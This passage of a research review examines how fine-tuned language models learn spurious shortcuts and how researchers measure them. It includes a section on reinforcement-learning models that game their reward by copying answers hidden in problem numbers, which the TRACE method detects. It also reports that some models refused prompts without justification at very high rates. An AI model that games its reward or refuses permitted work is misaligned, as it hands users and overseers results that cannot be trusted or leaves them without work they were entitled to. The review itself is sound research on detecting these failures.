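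Shuieh and colleagues report only accuracy. They don't include a run without the pattern, and they don't say how often the models' wrong answers fell between 1 and 5. Their scores, including the low ones after SFT, therefore can't show which of the four outcomes occurred.

### Hidden abilities and lost ones

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) shows how the two can differ with the examples of a student who passes a test by cheating and a knowledgeable student who fails it from anxiety. It argues that researchers studying language models look almost exclusively for cases like the first, in which a model succeeds without the underlying ability. Displacement is like the second case, since the model fails at something it can do.

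In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested whether an ability that seems to disappear during fine-tuning is really gone. They pretrained small models to count letters in a string, mainly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned them to count *b*. They varied the share of fine-tuning examples that had exactly one more *b* than *a*, using 0%, 50%, 80% or 100%. In these examples, a model could count *a* and add 1 instead of counting *b*.

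Models that had rarely counted *b* in pretraining learned this shortcut, did well only on test strings with the same pattern, and got much worse at counting *a*. But when the researchers had used a low learning rate for fine-tuning, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a*. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an intact ability a "wrapper". Models that had often counted *b* in pretraining mostly avoided the shortcut, as long as some fine-tuning examples lacked the pattern. This is encouraging for the Llama models, which could already solve most grade-school problems.

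Brief retraining can also reveal a hidden ability, but it may instead teach the ability again. Jain and colleagues therefore compared their models with one that had learned to count *b* before *a*. That model needed about 4,500 steps to count *a* perfectly. The models that had learned the shortcut needed about 3,000, and this difference is only modest evidence that the ability had survived. Those with more practice at counting *b* needed 100 to 1,000.

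A math model could learn a wrapper, meaning a habit added on top of skills that still work, such as ending every solution with a division. Its arithmetic would be intact, so removing the last step would restore the right answer.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses "spurious forgetting" to mean drops in performance that leave the underlying knowledge in place. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) identifies a cause that resembles a restricted answer range. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on facts about invented people. None of the new answers began with the same token as the answers to the old facts they tracked. Recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined.

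The researchers explain the collapse with a simplified model in which the internal representation *h* of each old fact changes at the rate

d*h*/d*t* = -αδ

α measures how much the questions have in common, and δ is the average error signal from the new facts. If the new answers are spread over the whole vocabulary, their error signals largely cancel out. If the answers all lie in one part of it, the signals add up and push every old fact toward that part. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, so the model still has the knowledge but gives the wrong answers. In OLMo, removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts. The slow decline remained because it came from changes to individual facts.

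Answers that all lie between 1 and 5 are also concentrated in one part of the vocabulary. But the intermediate numbers in the altered GSM8K problems are ordinary, so a similar push would mostly affect the final answer. Palit and colleagues studied recall of facts, and arithmetic may behave differently.

### Four premises and their weak points

The claim that a shortcut displaced reasoning combines four premises:

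1. The pattern was in the training data.
2. The model learned it there.
3. The model acts on it at test time.
4. Without the shortcut, the model would have solved the problem.

Researchers who plant a pattern know it was in the data, but they may have planted others with it. In the baseball card example, a model could also learn from the instruction to divide or from the unfinished rejected response. A second dataset with the same kind of instruction but widely spread answers would help separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the answer range.

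Even if a model's habit matches the pattern, the model may have had it before fine-tuning. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", which models sometimes complete with "bird". The researchers tested versions of OLMo 2 saved during pretraining and found that accuracy on such prompts fell sharply early on, then partly recovered. This suggests that the shortcut formed in pretraining. A model might likewise favor small numbers because they are common in ordinary text. Testing the model before fine-tuning would reveal this.

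An answer that fits the pattern may also have another cause. A model that writes 4 instead of 41 may have dropped a digit or stopped at an intermediate result. Looking inside the model can give better evidence. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews as shortcuts. They found attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that focused on the names and pushed the model toward a label before it had processed the whole review. Switching off those heads reduced the shortcut's effect. A restricted range would be harder to trace this way, because no word in the problem signals it.

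The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because "without the shortcut" can refer to the original model, a model fine-tuned on the same problems without the pattern, or the fine-tuned model with the shortcut switched off. If the original model solves the problem about Natalia's clips but fails after fine-tuning with or without the pattern, then fine-tuning caused the failure, but the pattern didn't. Researchers also need several attempts at each problem, because a model that solves a problem in seven out of ten attempts will sometimes succeed before fine-tuning and fail afterward by chance, even if its success rate hasn't changed.

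Zhou and colleagues tested the premise by disabling the shortcut. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 648 negated prompts, each with one right and one wrong candidate answer, and checked which answer the model considered more likely. It preferred the right one 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers then blocked the later attention layers from drawing information from the rest of the prompt. Accuracy rose to 67.8%, so the model had been processing "not" correctly in earlier layers and overriding the result. This is good evidence of displacement, although the 67.8% is somewhat inflated because it is the best result across all possible choices of the layer where the blocking began. Blocking removed only about a third of the errors, and the rest may have other causes.

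### Encoding and forgetting in image models

A shortcut can raise a network's error rate by making the network represent the spurious feature more strongly or by making it lose the core feature. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured both effects in image classifiers in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. Their three datasets had different spurious features: a digit stamped on the corner of a picture, the background behind a bird, and a person's gender when the task was to recognize blond hair. In the "skewed" training data, they altered 94% or 99% of the images so that this feature matched the label. In the "clean" data, the feature gave no information about the label.

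They then combined early layers trained on one kind of data with later layers trained on the other. Let *E*(early, late) be the error rate on clean test images, with *s* for layers trained on skewed data and *c* for layers trained on clean data. For the early layers,

encoding = *E*(*s*, *s*) - *E*(*c*, *s*)

forgetting = *E*(*s*, *c*) - *E*(*c*, *c*)

In the formula for encoding, the later layers always train on skewed data, so the difference in error measures how much the early layers increase the later layers' use of the spurious feature. In the formula for forgetting, the later layers always train on clean data, so any extra error means that the early layers no longer supply everything needed to recognize the object. Encoding and forgetting don't add up to the total increase in error, because they come from two separate ways of dividing it.

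Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each of four networks into six blocks and moved the boundary between early and late layers one block at a time. No single block accounted for the whole shortcut. In fine-tuned networks with 99% of images altered, encoding peaked between the second and fifth blocks, depending on the dataset and the network. The networks generally encoded the stamped digit in earlier blocks and gender in later ones. The final layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting.

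The word "forgetting" overstates this last result, because training only the final layer on clean data would have avoided 67% to 88% of the extra errors. For example, the network ResNet-18 misclassified 4.3% of the test pictures after clean training and 25.3% after training with a clearly visible digit. Training the final layer on clean data would have avoided about 16 of those 21 extra percentage points. The earlier layers still supplied most of the information needed to recognize the object, but the final layer relied on the digit instead. Most of the extra error was therefore displacement, and the remaining 5 points are closer to damage.

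Studies of language models also find that later layers override an ability that earlier layers retain, but the location differs. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, Zhou and colleagues found that the attention layers most important for processing "not" were around layer 14 and the shortcut was around layer 17. The last layers had little effect. Jain and colleagues often found wrappers in the second half of their models. The exact figures for image models probably don't apply to math fine-tuning. An image classifier picks one label, whereas a language model uses its final layer for every token of a solution, and a wrong intermediate number can spoil later steps even if every layer works normally from then on. The skewed image data also resembles the 90% datasets of Shuieh and colleagues much more than their 10% ones.

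### Valid shortcuts and where they fail

Skipping steps is often good math, so a shorter solution is not evidence that a model has learned a spurious shortcut. For example, 98 × 34 can be calculated by subtracting 2 × 34 = 68 from 100 × 34 = 3,400 to get 3,332. This method depends only on the numbers in the problem, whereas a spurious shortcut such as "answer with a number from 1 to 5" works only if the new problems resemble the training data.

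Models can still apply a valid method to a problem it doesn't suit. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 4,800 multiple-choice questions. Each problem has a version with an effective shortcut, a version where the shortcut helps only partly, and a control where no shortcut is supposed to work. For example, 71 + 28 - 27 is easy because 28 and 27 nearly cancel, but 71 + 28 - 118 has no such pair.

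The researchers asked five small or older models whether they could solve each problem much faster with mental math or a clever observation. The models answered no for only 0% to 21% of the controls. But some of their yes answers are defensible. For example, one control is 47 × 40, which a person can solve by calculating 47 × 4 = 188 and adding a zero.

The models' accuracy gives clearer evidence of misuse. When Zhuang and colleagues told the models to rely on easy calculations and estimation, Qwen3-8B used shortcuts on 88% of the four-digit controls, up from 25% with an ordinary request for step-by-step reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 65% to 53%. It could solve at least some of these problems by calculating, so the estimates displaced methods that worked. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Shuieh and colleagues fine-tuned, fell from 58% to 55%. GPT-4.1-mini also used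 many more shortcuts, but its accuracy rose from 76% to 83%, so using shortcuts more often doesn't always lower accuracy.

Prompts can also reveal abilities that don't show up with an ordinary prompt. GPT-4o-mini solved 87.2% of the four-digit controls when told to write out every calculation and avoid shortcuts, 65% with the ordinary prompt, and 63.0% when told to estimate. Most of the gap between the highest and lowest scores therefore came from more careful calculation, and little of it from estimation.

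Like an ordinary miscalculation, a misused estimate is easy to tell from a guess based on the range of training answers. Rounding 47 × 83 to 50 × 80 gives 4,000 instead of 3,901, which is wrong but far outside a training range of 1 to 5.

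## How shortcut use is measured

Accuracy is the easiest measure of shortcut use and the least informative. Other measures count the answers that match what a shortcut would produce, compare a model's answers to the same problem with and without a cue, or test how early in its reasoning the model can answer.

### Accuracy on a wider test

Shuieh and colleagues measured only accuracy, on a wider range of problems than the models had trained on. Accuracy can rule out a severe failure, such as guessing a number from 1 to 5 on most problems. If a model solves 75% of the problems with answers above 5, it guessed from that range on at most 25% of them, because every such guess is wrong.

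Accuracy is much worse at detecting small effects. All the math scores that Shuieh and colleagues report are multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which suggests a test of 500 problems. With a test that size, the choice of problems alone gives a score near 80% a margin of error of about ±3.5 points.

A mixed test can also hide a shortcut because the shortcut helps on some problems and hurts on others. Suppose 20 of 100 test problems have answers from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, a model solves 14 of those 20 and 60 of the other 80. Afterward, it solves 18 of the 20 and 56 of the 80. Its overall accuracy is 74% both times.

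### Accuracy where the pattern misleads

Scoring the two groups separately shows that accuracy rose from 70% to 90% on problems with small answers and fell from 75% to 70% on the rest. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen used the same approach for word overlap when they tested models on sentences where the overlap rule fails.

Testing for a restricted answer range requires problems with answers above 5. The irrelevant word is harder to reverse because the model writes it. A researcher could instead swap the first words in pairs like the baker solutions and check which solution the model assigns a higher probability.

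Low accuracy on large answers is not enough to show a shortcut, since large numbers are harder for many models anyway. The change in the gap is more informative:

(*A*<sub>small</sub> - *A*<sub>large</sub>) after fine-tuning - (*A*<sub>small</sub> - *A*<sub>large</sub>) before fine-tuning

Here *A* is the accuracy on each group. In the invented example, the gap goes from -5 to +20 points, a change of 25 points. Even this change doesn't show what the model wrote in place of the correct answers, so training on small results might just have made it worse at arithmetic with large ones.

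### Counting answers that follow the shortcut

The wrong answers help to separate those explanations. For the restricted range, the shortcut rate is

(number of answers from 1 to 5) / (number of problems with a correct answer above 5)

The three invented models below each answered 200 problems whose correct answers are above 5.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, from 1 to 5 | Other wrong answers | Accuracy | Shortcut rate |
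|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 4 | 46 | 75% | 2% |
| B | 150 | 20 | 30 | 75% | 10% |
| C | 150 | 46 | 4 | 75% | 23% |

These models have similar accuracy, but almost all of Model C's wrong answers are small numbers. Some ordinary mistakes also produce small numbers, so we need to compare Model C's share of such answers with the original model's.

The count also depends on how the researcher defines the shortcut. A model that has learned to add a closing division may get an answer between 1 and 5, such as 2.05, without guessing. Counting whole-number and fractional answers separately would identify many of these cases, and reading the last line of each solution would identify more.

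*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a similar rate to check whether text classifiers rely on patterns in their training data. In a standard language inference dataset, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction", but this doesn't show that a model uses the word. The test therefore uses examples that contain a cue such as "never" but whose correct label differs from the one associated with it. If the classifier predicts the associated label more often on these examples than on examples without the cue, it may be relying on the cue. This evidence is indirect, because sentences with "never" may differ from other sentences in more than that word.

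### The same question with and without the cue

A paired test removes most of those other differences by asking the same question twice. Let *s* be 1 if the model's answer follows the shortcut and 0 if it doesn't. Over *N* questions, the difference in rates is

Δ = (1/*N*) Σ (*s*<sub>with cue</sub> - *s*<sub>without cue</sub>)

For example, a model trained on problems like the one about baseball cards might give small numbers whenever a problem includes an instruction to divide. To test this, a researcher could add an instruction to divide by 1.0 to ordinary problems, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. Suppose a model gives a number from 1 to 5 on 34 of 200 problems with the instruction and on 10 of the 200 without it. Then Δ = 17% - 5% = 12 percentage points.

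The pairs also give direct evidence that the shortcut displaces correct solutions. If the model solves the plain problem but writes 4 when the harmless sentence is added, it has followed the shortcut on a problem it can otherwise solve. Here too, researchers need several attempts at each version.

The answer range is not a cue that can be removed from a problem, because changing the correct answer from 41 to 4 means changing the problem, and possibly its difficulty. A researcher can instead give the same problems to two models, one trained on the restricted range and one trained on unrestricted answers, and apply the same formula.

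Ravuru and Srivastava automate paired tests for text. One language model rewrites an example to remove the cue, a program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is the same. They then measure the drop in the probability that the classifier gives to the label associated with the cue. Of ten patterns they tested on language inference, the classifier BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same data. For sentiment classification, they found no pattern that the models relied on. When an example contains several cues, the rewrite normally removes them together, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to any one cue.

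A stricter test replaces a helpful cue with a misleading one. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on math problems, each preceded by its correct answer disguised as a problem number. They then replaced those numbers with wrong answers. The change should make a model fail only if it copies the number instead of solving the problem.

### Cutting the reasoning short

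The same researchers wanted to detect such copying without knowing the cue. In one of their problems, a horse earns and pays carrots as it moves around a chessboard, and the number 0 appears before the problem text. The trained model's solution looks like an attempt at the problem. It calculates 128 carrots earned and 126 paid, which leaves 2, but then gives the maximum as 0, the same number that appears before the problem.

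Their method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), assumes that a shortcut takes less work than solving the problem, so the model can give a rewarded answer before it has finished reasoning. It works as follows:

1. Let the model write its full reasoning, then cut it off at several points, such as after 25%, 50% and 75%.
2. At each point, end the reasoning and make the model answer immediately. For math, the researchers sampled five answers per point.
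3. Score these answers with the checker used in training, including any flaw in it, and take the average reward.
4. Plot the average reward against the percentage of reasoning kept. The area under this curve is the TRACE score.
5. Flag the response if its score is higher than the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

Written as a formula, the score is

TRACE = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *R*(*t*) d*t*

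where *R*(*t*) is the average reward when the model keeps a fraction *t* of its reasoning. The table gives two invented cases, with the area calculated by joining the points with straight lines.

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.275 |
| Model copies the answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |

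Both models end with a rewarded answer, but the second could give it almost from the start.

Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning and judged whether it was genuine. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had trained on problems that all came with the answer, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 and the larger model about 0.7. In a more realistic test, only about a quarter of the training problems came with the answer. In another, the checker accepted negative numbers on half of the problems. TRACE's score quickly rose above 0.8 in both tests, while the larger model's stayed lower. The larger model had particular trouble detecting the negative-number shortcut.

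Shortcuts that need some calculation are easier to see. When the researchers wrote the number as a sum, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12, models still learned to use it but took longer. They then had to write out the calculation, which a reader could spot.

TRACE would need a change to detect a preference for small numbers. If the correct answer is 41, an early guess of 3 earns no reward, so the curve stays low. Plotting how often the early answers fall between 1 and 5 would be more useful. A rate that stays high to the end of the reasoning would suggest a shortcut, while a rate that drops away as the model calculates would suggest a harmless first guess.

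TRACE can also give a high score to a model that isn't using a shortcut. A capable model may reach the answer to a grade-school problem after the first line, and a model that keeps writing after it has solved the problem will score high too. Comparing the model's score with the original model's on the same clean problems helps, but only if the original model doesn't already use the shortcut. On the law school logic questions, TRACE did worse than gradient fingerprints.

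### Searching for patterns nobody suspected

TRACE needs a reward to measure, but the researcher doesn't have to name the cue. Murray and colleagues developed two tools for a broader search. SURF finds prompts that make a model behave inappropriately, and TURF looks for the cause in the model's training data.

SURF starts with a written description of a type of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a large collection of prompt attributes, such as "The query is in Russian". In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes. The model being tested responds, and another model scores each response from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. SURF saves the prompts that produced the worst failures and weights each attribute by the sum of the scores of the saved prompts that contain it. Attributes with higher weights are chosen more often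 in the next round. An attribute in two saved prompts with scores of 90 and 70 has a weight of 160, so SURF will choose it four times as often as one that appears only in a prompt with a score of 40. The search usually settles within 5 to 15 rounds, and the researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel.

This revealed failures that few people would think to test for. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 could reply "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." A test of addition would miss this because the model gets the sum right.

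In one search, SURF looked for prompts that lead models to use mathematical language unnecessarily. Among the 75 prompts it returned for each model, the failure rate was 0% for three Claude 4.5 models, 4% for GPT-5.1, 13% for Tülu 3 and 24% for Grok 4.1 mini. The rates for unjustified refusals were much higher, reaching 100% for several models. Because SURF selects prompts that cause trouble, these rates are a poor guide to how often users would see the same failures. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the low math rates may mean either that the models rarely fail in this way or that the search worked badly. The math rates also measure when a model uses math, not whether its answers are right.

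TURF needs access to the training data, so the researchers applied it to Tülu 3, whose data is public. In preparation, a language model lists ten attributes of every training prompt and ten of every response, and TURF sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 groups of similar meaning. It then traces a failure in four steps:

1. List the attributes of the bad response and pick the one most responsible for the failure.
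2. Find the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data.
3. Count which groups of prompt attributes occur most often in the same training examples.
4. Check which attribute of the failing prompt belongs to the group with the highest count. This is the suspected trigger.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code that nobody had asked for when a prompt used formal language. TURF found formal, elaborate vocabulary in 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset.

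A high count doesn't prove that the attribute caused the failure, because some attributes are common throughout the data and would turn up often in any set of matches. The better test is to change the data and train again. Murray and colleagues did this for Tülu 3's tendency to reject true statements about inventions. The tendency weakened when they removed the suspect examples or added counterexamples.

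SURF would probably miss a restricted answer range, because it varies the prompts and the pattern is in the answers. TURF might find the pattern if someone had already noticed that the answers were small and the language model had listed "the answer is a small number" as an attribute.

### When a rising score misleads

All of these measures are designed to detect faults in a model's behavior, but a shortcut can also raise a score. The best-studied example is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained more than 20 points on MATH-500 from random rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the original model with a version trained on spurious rewards, which don't depend on sound reasoning. The retrained version did much better on MATH-500 but only marginally better on LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems that the model is unlikely to have seen in pretraining.

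One explanation is that the model had memorized MATH-500 and the training made it better at recalling the answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this by giving a model only the first part of each problem. They counted how often it completed the problem word for word and how often it gave the correct answer. One problem is to find how many positive integers *n* > 1 make 2<sup>24</sup> a perfect *n*th power. Given only the opening words, "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", the related model Qwen2.5-7B completed the question and correctly answered 7.

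When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the problems correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B answered only 2.4% correctly. When given 40% of the text, the Qwen model reproduced the rest exactly for 39.2% of the problems. On LiveMathBench, when given 60% of the text, it completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that the Qwen model had seen many of the MATH-500 problems before.

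Yan and colleagues ran the test before and after training on spurious rewards. On MATH-500 questions that the model had gotten wrong before and right afterward, it also became better at completing the partial problems. There was no clear improvement on LiveMathBench. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable:

perplexity = exp(-(1/*T*) Σ log *P*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub>))

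*T* is the number of tokens, and *P*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. During training, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text, including the questions, rose. The model was getting better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the questions. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

To test whether recall caused the gains, the researchers weakened a small set of neurons whenever a detector flagged a question as probably memorized. The model then missed 19 of the 128 MATH-500 questions it had started getting right. The detector flagged nothing on LiveMathBench. Recall therefore accounts for at least some of the gain, but the model still answered the other 109 MATH-500 questions correctly.

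The original model may already have been able to solve some of the problems it seemed to learn from training. In a related test, it solved 78% of the questions it had supposedly failed before training, so its earlier failures probably depended partly on how the researchers ran the test. Wu and colleagues found that the original Qwen model did much worse with its official chat template, a fixed layout for prompts, than without it. Much of its apparent gain from training only brought it back to the level it had reached without the template.

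Other experiments suggest that memorization can't be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, although it also relied mainly on MATH-500. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated math problems instead of old benchmarks, and some versions of OLMo 2 still improved with random rewards. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned any math from random tokens, so the training must have made it better at using skills it already had.

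Wu and colleagues had seen no reliable gain from random rewards when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. Their result is compatible with that of Mao and colleagues, because the two studies used different models and problems, and Mao and colleagues saw large gains in only some of their runs.

Answer format can also inflate a score. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, scored the same responses twice, once with grading programs from public code and once with a program that also recognizes answers outside a marked box. On 500 science questions, Qwen2.5-7B gained 30.6 points from reinforcement learning when graded by one of the public programs, but only 9.8 when graded by Lyu's. The other 20.8 points, or 68% of the gain, came from putting answers in the box. Across four pairs of models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the share was 82%. On GSM8K and MATH-500,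 it was close to zero with programs that read the box, because the models already put nearly all their answers there. Format is therefore a smaller concern for math, but grading saved responses a second time takes little work and would show whether a score reflects the answers or their format.

### Controls for a sound experiment

Researchers should run every test on both the original and the fine-tuned model, using the same prompts and grading. This reveals any shortcut use that existed before fine-tuning, but it can't separate the effect of the spurious pattern in the training data from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

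Separating the pattern's effect from that of fine-tuning itself requires a 0% condition, in which a copy of the model trains on the same number of examples with the same settings, but none of the examples contain the pattern. If accuracy falls by 10 points in this condition and by 12 with the pattern, the pattern accounts for about 2 points of the drop. When the pattern is a restricted range of answers, the control data should keep the extra instructions but let the answers vary widely.

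Learning how the effect grows with the share of training examples that contain the pattern requires testing several shares. Shuieh and colleagues used only 10% and 90%, which can't distinguish an effect that builds steadily from one that appears only above 80%. If the effect were already complete at 10%, the two scores would look the same and the pattern would seem harmless.

Finally, each condition needs repeated runs with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, because a single run can mislead. Shuieh and colleagues evaluated 162 checkpoints, but these came from only one run for each combination of model, dataset, method and share. Mao and colleagues report 16 runs with random rewards from the same OLMo 2 checkpoint, which started at 13.5%. The best run reached 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Random rewards are an extreme case, and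 results probably vary much less with fine-tuning on fixed solutions.

If the results of single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages of two conditions with *n* runs each has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). With σ = 2 points, the standard error is 2.8 points for one run per condition and 1.3 for five. A 4-point difference could easily be due to chance with one run per condition, but would be fairly good evidence of an effect with five.

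## How the share of spurious examples changes the effect

In the math experiments of Shuieh and colleagues, raising the share of spurious examples had no consistent effect on accuracy, although a pattern that makes a model worse at math should do more harm as its share grows. When they raised the share from 10% to 90%, average accuracy fell clearly in one of six combinations of pattern and training method, rose clearly in another, and barely changed in the other four.

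### Math accuracy at 10% and 90%

The table shows the three models' average accuracy, then the change in percentage points for the average and for each model. The changes are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Pattern | Method | 10% share | 90% share | Average change | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted answer range | SFT | 53.8% | 64.3% | +10.5 | +6.4 | +11.6 | +13.6 |
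| Restricted answer range | KTO | 80.0% | 75.1% | -4.9 | -3.2 | -5.8 | -5.6 |
| Restricted answer range | DPO | 78.7% | 77.9% | -0.7 | -0.4 | -0.6 | -1.2 |
| Word inclusion | SFT | 55.1% | 56.7% | +1.5 | +1.4 | -1.8 | +5.0 |
| Word inclusion | KTO | 80.2% | 80.7% | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Word inclusion | DPO | 77.5% | 78.1% | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |

The results for KTO on the restricted range come closest to the original worry. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 81.0% to 75.2%, and the 70-billion-parameter model's fell from 87.6% to 82.0%. With scores this high, the models still cannot have been guessing from 1 to 5 on most problems.

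SFT on the restricted range changed in the opposite direction, and by a larger amount. The 70-billion-parameter model's score rose from 62.2% to 75.8% when the share of spurious examples went from 10% to 90%. The narrow range of answers may not have caused this gain, because raising the share also gives many more training problems an extra instruction and an extra step, and may change how the solutions are worded. Any of these changes could have helped. SFT still scored below DPO and KTO at both shares, probably more because of the method than the pattern.

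With word inclusion, all six changes for DPO and KTO lie between +0.2 and +0.8 points. We would expect this if a model can add "the" to a solution without disturbing the arithmetic.

Shuieh and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive but suggest that larger models may be more robust. The KTO results don't support this, since the smallest model lost the least.

### How much of this is noise

The scores are all multiples of 0.2 points, so the test probably had 500 problems. With 1,000 problems, about half of the scores would end in an odd digit, and with 250, a score of 62.2% would be impossible.

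Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy score *s* on *n* independent problems as

√(*s*(1 - *s*)/*n*)

The standard error for a score of 80% on 500 problems is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. For the SFT scores, which are closer to 50%, it is about 2.2 points.

A change is the difference between two scores, each with its own error. Models tend to fail on the same problems, so part of the error cancels out when two models are tested on the same set. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models this way and found that the standard error of the difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. If the errors were independent, it would be √2 times as large, or about 2.5 points at a score of 80%. By this rule of thumb, a change of more than about 3.5 points for DPO and KTO, or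 4.4 for SFT, is unlikely to be due to chance.

Six of the 18 changes pass this test: the three SFT gains on the restricted range, the KTO losses of the two larger models, and the largest model's 5-point SFT gain on word inclusion. With 18 comparisons, about one would pass by chance, most likely the gain on word inclusion. That gain is also the only one of the six changes that fails if we treat the errors as independent.

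None of the DPO changes pass the statistical test. The pattern may still affect DPO, because the average change of -0.7 points is compatible with both no effect and a loss of about 3 points.

These limits cover only the choice of problems and the chance variation in a model's answers. Each score comes from a single training run, and Wang counts the random seed used in training as another source of noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If that were true here, the real errors would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large, and only the SFT gains of the two larger models on the restricted range would clearly exceed them. This may be too pessimistic, because Messing's work covers sources of variation such as the choice of AI judge, whereas Shuieh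 and colleagues graded the math answers with a fixed rule.

Sampling several answers to each problem would reduce part of the noise without new training. On MATH-500, which also has 500 problems, Wang found that the variation between a model's answers to the same problem usually contributed more than twice as much to the standard error as the choice of problems. Averaging over many answers could therefore reduce a standard error of 1.8 points to about 0.8 or less, but it would not reduce the differences between training runs.

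### When the pattern replaces the answer

Shuieh and colleagues found a much larger effect in document question answering, where a model reads a passage and answers a question about it. In the dataset they call "omission", the chosen response to every spurious example is "no answer". The table gives average accuracy when 10% and 90% of the examples are spurious.

| Pattern in the chosen responses | SFT | KTO | DPO |
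|---|---|---|---|
| Contain a particular word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 31.1% → 30.6% | 30.5% → 30.7% |
| Contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 30.4% → 31.7% | 31.1% → 30.2% |
| Come from the last 70% of the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.2% → 29.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% |
| Are all "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.7% → 20.0% | 30.9% → 28.4% |

The SFT models lost an average of 35.7 points on "no answer", and all three fell sharply. The largest model fell the most, from 47.2% to 7.0%. The KTO average combines very different results. The 8-billion-parameter model fell from 29.7% to 6.9%, while the 70-billion-parameter model lost only 2.9 points.

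The collapse after SFT is too large to be noise. The questions come from QuAC, a dataset with several questions about each passage, and Miller warns that the usual formula understates the standard error when questions are grouped this way. In a similar dataset, the corrected standard error was three times as large as the usual one. Even if the test had only 500 questions and its standard error were tripled, the drop after SFT would be more than five standard errors.

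The pattern does so much damage because it replaces the answer. A model can add a word or a date to a correct answer, but if it responds "no answer", it will be wrong whenever the passage contains the information. The training response is also the same for every question, so the question doesn't help the model predict it. With the altered math problems, by contrast, the model still has to do the arithmetic to predict the solution.

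A rough calculation shows how closely the SFT models followed the training data. Suppose a model says "no answer" as often as its training examples did, is always wrong when it does, and otherwise scores 46.6%, like the models trained with the irrelevant word at a 10% share. Its accuracy would be 0.9 × 46.6% = 41.9% after training at 10%, and 0.1 × 46.6% = 4.7% after training at 90%. The models trained at 10% actually scored 46.5%, so the pattern barely lowered their accuracy. Those trained at 90% scored 10.8%, only a little better than if they had copied the training rate.

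The loss on late answers fits the same explanation. A model that takes the shortcut of picking answers only from the last 70% of a passage will miss correct answers near the beginning.

The instruction-following results add little. When the spurious examples limited responses to a three-word vocabulary, accuracy fell from 38.5% to 32.9% with SFT and from 40.1% to 37.1% with DPO, but rose from 38.4% to 39.9% with KTO. On the other two instruction datasets, most models scored at or near zero at both shares, so their scores could hardly drop.

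### What two shares leave open

Many curves can fit two points. The next table shows three invented curves that all pass close to the average KTO scores on the restricted range.

| Share of spurious examples | Steady loss | Loss above a threshold | Early loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.6% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| 10% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 50% | 77.6% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| 90% | 75.1% | 75.1% | 75.1% |

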